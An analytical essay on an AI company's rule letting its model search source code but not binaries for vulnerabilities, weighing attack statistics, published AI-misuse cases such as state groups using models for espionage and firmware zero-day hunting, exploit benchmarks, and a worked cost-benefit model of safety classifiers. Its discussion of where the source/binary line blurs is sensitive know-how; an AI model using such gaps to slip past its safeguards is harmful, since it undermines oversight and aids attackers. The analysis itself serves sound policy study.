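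This is a good argument for allowing source-code searches, but it only partly justifies blocking searches of binaries. Developers who have the source would lose little whether Anthropic kept the block or lifted it. The block hurts a smaller group, researchers without the source, but the size of that group is a poor measure of the harm. One researcher who finds a serious flaw in a widely used router may protect millions of people. The router's maker could have found the flaw first, but some makers don't look for flaws and others have gone out of business.

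Developers sometimes have to deal with binaries too, because many products include components that a supplier delivers only in compiled form. A flaw in such a component can endanger the whole product. Under the rule, a developer without vetted access can ask Opus 5 to search the rest of the program for vulnerabilities, but not the supplier's component.

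## What do attackers start from?

Anthropic's rule also rests on the claim that people who search binaries for flaws are more likely than others to be planning an attack. There is some public evidence of how attackers work. Google counts the new flaws that attackers exploit, investigators publish how intruders got in, and AI companies describe accounts they have banned. Nobody compiled these records to compare source code with binaries, so we often have to infer what an attacker worked from.

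### New flaws are mostly in closed products

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. The count doesn't separate open-source products from closed ones, but a rough sort is possible. Charrier and colleagues place 21 of the flaws in security and networking products for businesses, such as firewalls and remote-access systems. SecurityWeek's *Google*, a news report on the count, gives totals for the most affected makers, including 25 for Microsoft, 11 for Google and 8 for Apple.

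| Products | Zero-days exploited in 2025 | Can outsiders normally read the source code? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25 | Mostly no |
| Security and networking products | 21 | Mostly no |
| Apple | 8 | Mostly no, though Apple publishes some parts |
| Google | 11 | Mostly yes, if most were in Chrome and Android |
| All others | 25 | Mixed |

By this classification, about 54 of the 90 flaws (60%) were in products that outsiders normally have only as binaries. The true share is probably higher, because the last row includes closed products such as Oracle's business software. Some attacks used flaws of both kinds. One combined flaws in Chrome and the Linux kernel, which are open source, with a flaw in a proprietary graphics library for phones.

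The count can't show which artifact the attackers used. An attacker may have found a flaw in a closed product by reading stolen source code or by sending unusual input to a running copy. Charrier and colleagues report that injection flaws, where a product runs an outsider's input as a command, were common in business equipment with a web interface. Testers often find such flaws without opening any of the product's files.

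An attacker who exploits a flaw in an open-source product may also have used the binary. Roughly 35% of the 90 flaws involved errors in how a program handles memory. Exploiting such an error often depends on how the compiler arranged the program, so an attacker who found it in the source may still need the binary to write the exploit. But Anthropic blocks exploit writing from both source code and binaries, so it doesn't need a separate rule about binaries to stop that work.

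The count also misses attacks that nobody detected. Routers, firewalls and similar devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers, and Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low. A higher figure would further raise the share of closed products. The researchers also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding attacks on browsers. Counting those attacks could lower the share, because the code of Chrome and Firefox is largely open.

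Most of these flaws are unlikely to have come from conversations with an AI model. Investigators have linked fewer than half of them to a known attacker. For the first time since Google began counting, companies that sell spyware accounted for more of the linked flaws than government espionage groups did. Both can employ their own specialists. The count shows that attackers value flaws in closed products, but it doesn't measure how many people who bring binaries to a chatbot are attackers.

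### A patch points to the flaw

Attackers can avoid searching for a vulnerability themselves by working from a published patch, in both open-source and closed-source software. Anthropic's rule permits an attacker to give Opus 5 the source code of an open-source patch and ask what was wrong with the earlier version, as long as the request stops short of an exploit. But the rule appears to block the same question about two binaries.

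A patch can help an attacker even if the maker doesn't announce it. In late 2025 Google obtained an exploit that combined several flaws in a SonicWall remote-access product. SonicWall had fixed one of them in March 2024 without listing it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and another in January 2025. Only the last step needed a flaw SonicWall didn't yet know about. Charrier and colleagues don't say how the attackers learned of the quietly patched flaw. The attackers may have studied the patch or found the flaw independently.

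Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that attackers now take an average of minus seven days to exploit a flaw, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary by a security company. This means exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch or public disclosure. Zero-days pull the average below zero. For example, one flaw exploited 30 days before its patch and another exploited 16 days after would also average minus seven. The average therefore doesn't show how long attackers take to turn a new patch into an exploit.

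Other evidence suggests that this time is shrinking. Charrier and colleagues see more groups exploiting flaws soon after disclosure, and they think espionage groups linked to China now develop exploits faster and share them more widely.

Defenders, meanwhile, have become slower to fix known flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes the latest yearly breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, which covers how 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already under attack. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Many systems therefore still have known flaws that an attacker can use without having to find new ones.

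### Most break-ins need no new flaw

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and finds that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability. That made vulnerabilities the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, the share that began with a vulnerability rose from 20% the year before, while the share that began with stolen or guessed login details fell from 22% to 13%.

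Mandiant's figures are similar, although they come from its own investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that exploits were the first step in 32% of intrusions in 2025. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, came second with 11%, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SecurityWeek lists earlier compromises at 10%, stolen credentials at 9% and email phishing at 6%. These shares exclude cases where Mandiant could not establish how the intruder got in.

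So about two thirds of intrusions began with something other than an exploit. The share that needed a *new* flaw was smaller than the remaining third, because both headline figures combine zero-days with flaws that already had patches. Help Net Security blames slow patching for the rise in Verizon's figure and notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Verizon suggested attackers may already have been using AI to find more flaws.

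Attackers also use passwords after they first get in. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some point. It is harder to measure how often attackers get in through misconfiguration, but such weaknesses can go unfixed for a long time. When Verizon looked at weak passwords and badly set permissions among companies' outside suppliers, half of the problems took nearly eight months or longer to fix.

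An attacker who telephones a help desk or logs in with a stolen password has no program to analyse. These attacks aren't evidence about who searches binaries for flaws, since the people behind them may never do it. But they limit what the rule can achieve, because even a perfect block on searching binaries for flaws would leave most of the common ways into a network open.

### What offenders gave AI models

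Only an AI company can see what attackers give its models. The largest published sample is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 67% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network.

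The catalogue describes actions, so the study has no total for source code or binaries. Developing malware, the most common form of misuse in the sample, doesn't require a copy of anyone else's program, because a person can start from a written request or their own code. Anthropic prohibits malware development under a separate part of its policy.

The count below covers 16 individual cases of intrusion, malware development or vulnerability finding. Six come from Anthropic's reports of November 2025 and September 2026, seven from Google's report of May 2026, and three from case studies that OpenAI published in October 2025. The companies describe what offenders did but rarely list the files offenders supplied, so some of the sorting is a judgement. Three cases each appear in two rows.

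| What the offenders worked on | Cases | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Live systems | 8 | All six Anthropic cases; attacks on a Japanese technology firm; the phone malware PromptSpy |
| Binaries, including firmware and phone apps | 3 | A Chinese-speaking exploit group; criminals linked to ShinyHunters; a group that studied router firmware |
| Other people's source code (probably) | 3 | A French-speaking hacktivist; criminals with a flaw in an open-source administration tool; users of a collection of old vulnerability reports |
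| Only text, public vulnerability records or attack tools | 5 | The groups APT27 and APT45; all three OpenAI cases |

Live systems come up most often. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out much of an attack. According to Fortune (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations. In such cases the model runs commands and reads the replies, and the user may not need to supply a file.

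Attackers can find new flaws this way too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used camera-streaming services' APIs to find errors in how the services checked users' permissions, then exploited those errors to watch victims' live video. A rule about source code and binaries doesn't cover that kind of search.

The same report contains the best public evidence for Anthropic's view of binaries. A group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, had Claude examine decompiled firmware and other compiled software from security and networking companies. The work continued while the group's members were away. One part of the operation produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also used its own laboratory to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and it targeted several government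 organisations, trying to exploit the kinds of equipment it had studied.

Anthropic published this case in September 2026, two months after it introduced the rule, but it had been disrupting the operations in the report since December 2025. It may have had this group in mind when it described binary searches as more commonly offensive. The attempted break-ins distinguish the group from a team of security researchers. Two members were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company.

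Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports another search for flaws in compiled software. A group Google calls UNC2814 posed as a security auditor and asked Google's Gemini model to help look for vulnerabilities in router firmware. A consultant checking a customer's router could honestly make much the same request.

In the third binary case, a criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and decompiled them. He was looking for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside, rather than programming flaws. Ordinary software can do this kind of search, and Anthropic doesn't make clear how much of it Claude did. So only two of the 16 cases clearly involve searching binaries for programming flaws.

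Attackers seem to have searched source code about as often. Google found criminals preparing to use a zero-day in a popular open-source administration tool. The flaw let someone who already had a password skip the second login check. Google is confident that an AI model other than Gemini helped find the flaw and write the exploit, which looked like typical AI output, with textbook explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw was a contradiction in the developer's logic, a kind of mistake that is easier to notice in readable source code. Google can't see what the criminals gave the model, but the tool's source code was public, so they didn't need to start from a binary.

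The French-speaking hacktivist used a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, the open-source website software, to take over at least four sites. Claude helped develop the exploit, and the hacktivist also used AI agents to review code. Google describes other attackers experimenting with a Claude add-on built from more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, which helps the model recognise flaws in code. Under Anthropic's current rule, they could all use Claude to search open-source code for flaws, but the classifiers should stop it from writing an exploit.

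None of the cases in the last row involves searching an unfamiliar program. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests about publicly known flaws and tested exploits for them. APT27, a Chinese group, got help with software that probably manages a network that hides where attacks come from. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), Russian-speaking criminals wanted ChatGPT to improve malware that steals passwords and gives remote control of a computer. OpenAI also banned Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware and phishing, and described a group apparently working for Chinese intelligence that wanted phishing messages and scripts.

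The count leaves out scams and influence campaigns, which would add many more cases of plain text. For example, both operations in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used the model mainly to produce social media comments and images. The count also leaves out a group that sold fake access to Claude, because Anthropic doesn't describe what the group gave the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's newer reports, from September and November 2026, aren't included either.

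### What AI companies can and cannot see

These 16 cases are not a representative sample of attackers. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A group that finds a dozen possible zero-days in firmware is much more likely to appear in such a report than a criminal who wants a better phishing email. Guru and colleagues used a broader sample, but they also included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

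A company can also describe only the attackers it notices. Claude's safeguards can detect a request for ransomware, and an investigator can see that an account is running commands on a victim's network. Someone looking for flaws in an open-source project to attack it is harder to spot, because thousands of developers look for flaws in such projects every day. If Anthropic monitors searches for flaws in binaries more closely than searches in source code, it will catch more of the attackers who use binaries, and its records will make binary work look more offensive than it is.

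None of the three companies can see attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI reports that Chinese plans for online operations against critics and foreign governments emphasise locally run models. A skilled group with valuable zero-days has a particular reason not to send its work to an American company. The companies could therefore be missing a good deal of binary analysis, and the two clear cases may understate how often attackers do it.

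The public record supports a limited version of Anthropic's claim. Most exploited zero-days are in closed products, and attackers without stolen source code often have to study the binary to find flaws in them. At least one group used Claude to do this on a large scale. But these sources cover only attackers. Determining whether most people who search binaries for flaws are attackers would also require counting the firmware auditors, bug hunters and students who send the same requests. Anthropic could do much to settle this by reviewing a random sample of requests to search binaries for flaws from before the block and publishing how many came from accounts it has since linked to an attack.

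## How well do AI models handle source code and binaries, and where does the boundary blur?

Source code is technically more useful to a model than a binary, even though Anthropic lets everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws and blocks the same search in binaries. Anyone with a program's source code can compile it into a binary, though the result may differ slightly from the one the maker ships. They also have the names and comments that compilation removes, and often a history of past changes, which a binary doesn't contain. Anthropic has described how Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, looked through old fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had addressed.

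### What models achieve with source code

Four of the tests in the Opus 5 system card measure how well a model finds or exploits flaws in software. All four use open-source programs, and Anthropic ran them with the safeguards off.

| Test | What the model gets | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | An open-source program and a place to feed in data | At least a crash on 79.4% of targets, full control on 4 | At least a crash on 80%, full control on 13 |
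| Firefox 147 | Known crashes and the browser's JavaScript engine | 131 exploits in 250 attempts | 221 exploits in 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | Source code, compiled builds and the patch for a known flaw | 99 full exploits | 132 full exploits |
| ExploitGym | Source code, build settings and an input that triggers a known flaw | Close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit | Ahead of Opus 5 |

Only OSS-Fuzz requires the model to find a flaw itself, in a fully patched program and with no hint about where one might be. Opus 5 rarely produced a complete exploit, although it came within one grade of full control on six targets besides the four in the table.

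In ExploitGym, the model starts from one of 869 known flaws. Of these, 502 are in ordinary programs, 186 in the Linux kernel and 181 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. To succeed, the model must run its own code and read a secret that the program should not let it reach.

Opus 5 produced exploits far more often when it started from a known flaw. The comparison is rough because the tests use different programs and the Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's defences. But it suggests that finding a usable flaw is still a large part of the work, as is exploiting it.

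AI models have quickly become better at writing exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested eight publicly available models on 41 flaws in V8 in May 2026. Only GPT-5.5 ever ran its own code, and on only one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which wasn't available to the public, did so on 18. By late July, Opus 5 had produced 99 exploits for the same 41 flaws, counting repeated successes on the same flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that Mythos Preview also picked out 40 of 100 public Linux kernel flaws that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those.

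These results show that a model can build exploits without having to work from a binary alone. If Anthropic allowed every kind of work on source code, an attacker could ask Opus 5 to find a flaw in an open-source program and then to exploit it. Anthropic's separate block on exploit writing prevents the second step, so much of the protection comes from that block. It offers less protection against a skilled attacker who can write the exploit and only needs help finding the flaw.

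That attacker could also get help elsewhere. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects, tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw from the source code. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, succeeded 84.5% of the time when run inside Claude Code. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. But in APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reports repeating the kind of discoveries that made Mythos Preview famous, using ordinary commercial models and a program that coordinated their work. Blocking Claude from searching source code for flaws would therefore hinder attackers less than it might seem.

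### What models achieve with binaries

Models find flaws in binaries too. In the most thorough public test so far, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the compiled files of 12 Windows components, including the file system and network software. The models had a disassembler and a debugger, but no source code or hints about where to look. Claude Opus 5 was one of the seven, presumably with its cyber blocks lifted.

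Over 204 runs, the models found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. The models cost about $53,500 to run, or roughly $370 per flaw. An automated system replayed each crash on fresh machines, and a language model checked that the explanation fitted the crash and that the flaw was not a duplicate. The language model also estimated each flaw's severity, including whether an attacker could use it to gain higher privileges or run code remotely. In a separate check, its ratings matched the vendor's labels 95% of the time. But a flaw only had to crash Windows to count, so no working exploit has confirmed these estimates.

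The leading closed models found between 25 and 116 flaws each, while the three open-weight models found between 13 and 19. An attacker who can't use the best models is therefore at a greater disadvantage on this kind of work than on CyberGym, where an open-weight model does very well. This supports Anthropic's choice of what to block, but only weakly, because the two tests differ in difficulty as well as in the type of artifact.

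In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, however, McIntosh (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to look for flaws in a Windows service that runs with high privileges. The model confirmed a previously unknown flaw 76 minutes after the first request, having spent about an hour setting up its tools and only 13 minutes reading decompiled code. McIntosh then repeated the search with open-weight models on local machines. GLM found the flaw unaided, and most of the others found it after a nudge.

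Opus 4.8, the fallback for requests that Anthropic blocks on Opus 5, can therefore find a serious flaw in a closed product. McIntosh has more than 15 years' experience and has written reverse engineering tools, so a beginner might not get the same result. He also says that the local models needed "a lot less convincing", which suggests that Claude didn't always cooperate at once.

Older models could already do some of this work. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested models on 20 compiled Windows components containing 64 vulnerable functions that other programs could call. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 61 of them, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, found 49. A specialised system built on the same models found all 64. The paper also reports that models had to be able to run the program to confirm a flaw, and that neither model confirmed any of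 40 cases when it couldn't run the program.

Models had more trouble recovering information that compilation removes. *REBENCH* (2026) tested them on binaries from 96 projects and found that restoring names and types remained difficult. A model can apparently find a flaw in a function without knowing the function's original name.

### What Anthropic's own research adds

Anthropic has published less about binaries than about source code, probably because it can test a model on an open-source project without asking anyone. Its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* principles cover flaws it finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software only where it has authorisation to do the research.

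The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Opus 5 provide little evidence of how well it can read an unfamiliar binary. The results that Anthropic published come from simulated networks, where the model tries to move from machine to machine by exploiting weak settings, old software and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed one simulated company network in eight of ten attempts.

Help Net Security reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser, which must include closed products such as Windows. Anthropic attributes the model's exploit skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, developers can't easily build a model that is good at repairing software but poor at attacking it, and have to rely on safeguards such as classifiers.

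In October 2026 Anthropic gave more detail about a later, unreleased model in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes five attack chains. A single flaw usually doesn't get an attacker far into a modern browser or phone, because each layer of protection limits the damage. A chain uses several flaws in turn to get through the layers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists what each chain could do. The third column below adds whether outsiders can read the code.

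| Platform | Effect | Is the source code public? | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on the computer after a visit to a web page | Mostly | October 2026 |
| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites where the user is signed in | Partly | June 2026 |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone that the attacker is holding | Mostly | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Windows | Crashes a server over the network | No | April 2026 |
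| Linux | Takes full control of some servers over the network | Yes | October 2026 |

Anthropic built the exploits in a laboratory and reported every flaw to the software's maker before publishing. It had also reported 62 flaws in Chrome that Google rated critical or high and has since fixed.

The five chains are weaker evidence about binaries than the list of platforms suggests. Four of the platforms are at least partly open source, and the only fully closed one, Windows, produced the least serious result, a crash. The model may not have used the public source code, but the chains fit the pattern in the benchmarks, where the most powerful exploits have targeted software with public source code.

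It is also hard to tell how much the model did by itself. Anthropic says people provided the initial prompts and did little else, but The Hacker News points out that Anthropic doesn't say how much people contributed to each step. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for some of the patches. Outsiders can confirm the patches, but they can't check how the model worked.

### The same program in both forms

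The most informative test would compare what one model finds in the same programs when given only the source code and when given only the binaries. No public benchmark appears to do this. Of the ten earlier benchmarks that Kim and colleagues compare with their own, seven never restrict the model to a binary. Xiao and colleagues used both source code and binaries, but for two different products, Firefox and Windows, so their results can't separate the effect of the file type from differences between the products.

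Kim and colleagues varied what the model received along with the binary. When they withheld the debug symbols, including the function names, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws. When they took away the disassembler, it found 67% fewer. It found about a fifth more when they replaced Ghidra, a free disassembler, with either of two commercial ones.

A model that would have found 100 flaws with the symbols finds about 63 without them, a drop of 37%. Source code also includes comments and the programmer's own structure, so the gap between source code and a bare binary is probably wider than that. Attackers can download the symbols for Windows from Microsoft, but a router's maker is much less likely to publish them.

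Researchers could measure the full gap without much new work. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) presents SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering test of whether models' success with source code carries over to binaries. According to the paper, experts wrote each program from scratch, at an average of about 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen it in training. The experts therefore have the source code of every binary. They would need to plant or find flaws in the programs and run each model on both the source code and the binary.

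If a model could find vulnerabilities in a binary almost as well as in its source code, keeping the source secret would give software makers little protection, and blocking models from searching binaries would deny attackers something valuable. The block would deny them less if the model did much worse with the binary.

### Material that is neither one nor the other

The tests above treat source code and binaries as separate inputs, but much real material fits neither category neatly. Anthropic defines neither term, so there are at least two reasonable ways to sort this material. One is by form, whether the file is readable text or compiled instructions. The other is by who normally has it, which is closer to Anthropic's reason for the rule.

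| Material | Sorted by form | Sorted by who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiled code | Source code | Binary, because it comes from the shipped program |
| Bytecode | Binary | Binary, because every customer gets it |
| Minified script | Source code | Binary, because every visitor to the website gets it |
| Firmware with open-source parts | Binary | Mixed, because the source code of some parts is public |
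| A developer's project folder | Both | Source code, because the developer wrote most of it |

**Decompiled code** is the most important case, because it is what a model mostly reads when it works on a binary. McIntosh's search consisted of 13 minutes of reading it. If Anthropic counted it as source code, the block on binaries would cover little of the work. Anthropic's stated concern about attackers who lack the source code also applies fully to someone who has only a decompiler's output. But a company that has lost its source code may have only decompiled code to work from when it repairs its program. Anthropic doesn't say how it treats either user. OpenAI is clearer, because it offers vetted defenders help with binary reverse engineering, which normally includes decompilation.

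Programs in Java and C# usually ship as bytecode, which is instructions for a program called a virtual machine rather than for the processor. Bytecode keeps much more of the original source code than an ordinary binary does. A Java version of the online shop's shipping function would normally keep its name after compilation, though not its comment, and a decompiler could often produce something close to the original text. Many Android apps ship in a similar form. A developer could fairly describe bytecode as a compiled binary, and Anthropic's wording seems to include it, though not by name. The case for blocking it has to depend on who has the file, because compilation removes relatively little of the original.

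Websites send JavaScript to the browser as text, and developers often minify it first by removing comments and spaces and shortening names. The minified script is still source code in form, because nobody has compiled it and a browser can run it directly, but it lacks much of what a binary lacks. Any visitor can download it, while the developer keeps the readable original. A security tester checking a client's website may have only the minified version, and Anthropic hasn't specified in its rule whether the tester may ask Opus 5 to search it.

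Firmware can be partly open and partly closed. For example, manufacturers build EDK II, which is open source, into server firmware. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II. Anthropic is working with manufacturers, including Supermicro, on fixes that may take months.

The owner of a server may want to know whether it has the flaw. Anyone may ask Opus 5 to examine the public EDK II code, but finding out which version the manufacturer used and what it changed requires examining the firmware image. Checking for a known flaw is less risky than looking for a new one, but Anthropic's rule on binaries makes no exception for such checks. It is also unclear from the rule how to treat an image whose source code is partly public.

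An agent's workspace often contains both source code and binaries. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley gave the model V8's source code and change history, a debugger and up to nine compiled builds for each flaw. A developer's folder is similar on a smaller scale, because programmers compile and test their code many times a day. An agent that notices a possible flaw in the source code will usually run the compiled program to check whether the flaw is real.

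Anthropic could apply its rule to the project as a whole or to each of the agent's steps. Judging the whole project would let developers confirm flaws in their own software, but it might also allow a search of a supplier's compiled component in the same folder. Judging each step would protect that component, but it could interrupt a developer who runs a debugger on a program they just compiled from their own code. Anthropic's classifiers have to apply one approach or the other in practice, even if the written rule doesn't specify which, and developers have no published definition they could use to predict the result.

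## How much does the type of file reveal about intent?

Even if a classifier labeled every file correctly as source code or a binary, the label would help identify attackers only if attackers and defenders used the two in different proportions. How much it helped would also depend on how rare attackers are. The example below combines these two factors, using invented numbers.

### A worked example

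Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests to find vulnerabilities, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Suppose also that 60% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones involve a binary, and that all the others involve source code.

| Requests (invented numbers) | Malicious | Legitimate | Legitimate requests for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binaries | 600 | 99,900 | about 167 |
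| Source code | 400 | 899,100 | about 2,248 |
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 |

If the company blocks binaries, it stops 600 malicious requests and 99,900 legitimate ones, or about 167 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Blocking source code would stop about 2,248 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

The base rate, or the share of all requests that are malicious, is one in 1,000 here, so the odds are 1 to 999 before anyone looks at the file. The likelihood ratio measures how far the type of file should change those odds. A malicious request is six times as likely as a legitimate one to involve a binary (60% against 10%), so a binary has a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 999, or about 1 to 167. Source code has a likelihood ratio of 40% divided by 90%, or about 0.44, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 2,248.

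In this example, requests that involve a binary are six times as likely to be malicious as requests overall, so a binary is a real warning sign. But only about 0.6% of requests that involve one are malicious, because attackers are so rare to begin with.

Anthropic's justification could mean that most searches of binaries are malicious. With the percentages above, that would require about 143,000 of the million requests, or one in seven, to be malicious. It could also mean only that attackers are more common among people with binaries than elsewhere, which requires just a likelihood ratio above 1. This second claim is much easier to believe, but it doesn't by itself justify a block, because a ratio slightly above 1 would barely change the odds that a request is malicious.

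### When should a company treat the two differently?

Let H be the harm that the company averts by stopping one malicious request, and B the benefit that people lose when it blocks one legitimate request, in the same units. Blocking binaries averts 600 × H and costs 99,900 × B. It does more good than harm if

600 × H > 99,900 × B, which means H/B > 166.5.

For source code the condition is

400 × H > 899,100 × B, which means H/B > 2,247.75.

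A rule that blocks binaries and allows source code is best only when H/B is between about 167 and 2,248. The company should allow both kinds of search if H/B is below that range and block both if it is above. For example, if each blocked legitimate request costs $100 of work, the rule is best when stopping a malicious request averts between about $16,700 and $225,000 of harm.

Anthropic's July post on Fable 5's safeguards gives some indication of where the company thinks the ratio lies. It cites a long-held view in the security community that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm. If the same is true of all requests to a model taken together, then H/B is below 999 in the example. The block on binaries makes sense only if H/B is above 167, so Anthropic's two positions are consistent, at least with these numbers.

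The result depends heavily on how many attackers use binaries. The next table changes only that percentage.

| Malicious requests that involve binaries | Block binaries if H/B is above | Block source code if H/B is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 167 | about 2,248 |
| 20% | about 500 | about 1,124 |
| 10% | 999 | 999 |
| 5% | 1,998 | about 946 |

At 20%, the range in which the rule is best shrinks to between about 500 and 1,124. At 10%, attackers and defenders use binaries equally often, so the file type is no evidence of intent and there is no such range. At 5%, the rule would be backwards, and a company with an H/B of 1,500 would do best to block source code and allow binaries.

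The base rate of malicious requests moves both limits up or down without changing the ratio between them. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious and 60% of those used binaries, the limits would be about 17 and 223, and the upper would still be 13.5 times the lower. A company with an H/B of 500 should allow source-code searches when 1,000 of the million requests are malicious, but block them when 10,000 are. A rise in misuse could therefore justify blocking source-code searches even if attackers used binaries in the same share of their requests.

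### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that all malicious requests are equally harmful. A flaw in a firewall that thousands of companies use may be worth more to an attacker than a flaw in a small open-source tool, and the firewall is more likely to be available only as a binary. Suppose a malicious binary request does four times as much harm as a malicious source-code request, and attackers use binaries no more often than anyone else. Blocking binaries would then be worthwhile at an H/B of about 250, where H is the harm from a malicious source-code request, while blocking source code would still require 999. This could justify the rule even if the type of file revealed nothing about intent, but Anthropic's justification is different because it concerns who searches binaries.

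Benefits vary too, since developers can usually fix the flaws they find, while customers usually have to wait for the maker.

The example also counts requests rather than the people sending them. The 600 malicious requests might come from 600 people or from one persistent group. Blocking a request achieves little if the same person tries again and gets through. But if one account sends hundreds of suspicious requests, the company has much better evidence than any single file could provide, and it can ban the account.

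H includes only the harm that the block prevents. If half of the attackers would get equally good help from another tool, H is half as large. Anthropic reasons this way about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Its draft scale for rating their severity includes a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. B can also be smaller than it looks, since a user whose request Anthropic blocks on Opus 5 may still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

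Even a crude rule has some value if users can predict which requests it will allow. The rule may also affect how software makers behave. In *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz remarks that the rule favours makers who share only their compiled binaries. Fewer outsiders can use Claude to look for flaws in a product whose maker keeps the source code secret. That protects the product from some attackers, but it also spares the maker some embarrassing reports from researchers.

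The example also assumes that the classifier never makes mistakes. If it missed one binary request in ten, malicious and legitimate alike, it would still block 167 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The ratio is worse for mistakes on source code. A classifier that wrongly blocked 1% of source-code searches would stop four malicious requests and 8,991 legitimate ones. It can also be hard to tell which file a request involves. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article, the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, and any of it can trigger a fallback. A programming agent might set off the classifier with a file that the user never mentioned.

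### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's published block rates give some idea of how many harmless requests the classifiers stop. They aren't enough to fill in the table at the start of the worked example, because they don't show how many of the people making the requests are attackers.

The first of three tests in the safeguards-coverage section of the Opus 5 system card compares block rates on real vulnerability-finding requests, which Anthropic sampled from its monitoring probes. Opus 5 blocked far fewer source-code searches than Fable 5 and slightly fewer binary searches. The new permission explains the large drop but not the small one, because Anthropic still intended to block binary searches. The classifiers seem to have become a little less thorough at catching them. The system card shows the results in a chart and gives no percentages in the text. Because the sample came from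 the probes, it probably contains few of the searches that the probes missed.

Another test measured harm coverage, the share of known harmful examples that the classifiers flag. The examples covered both prohibited uses and high-risk dual use. Opus 5 had nearly the same coverage as Fable 5. SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task in an earlier test that included no attempts to evade them. Anthropic gives no separate figure for binaries in the harm coverage test.

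Mowshowitz calls the change from Fable 5 to Opus 5 a great trade for anyone who can accept 99% instead of 100%. In the worked example, giving up one percentage point of coverage on binaries would let six more malicious requests through. At an H/B of 500, that is worthwhile if it spares more than 3,000 legitimate requests. Whether Anthropic's change was a great trade therefore depends on how many legitimate requests it spared.

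In the remaining test in that section, which is the most relevant to this question, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5 would have blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5. All of this work was in the benign category, which Fable 5's classifiers were not supposed to block, so these blocks are false positives, meaning harmless requests that a classifier stops by mistake or as part of its safety margin.

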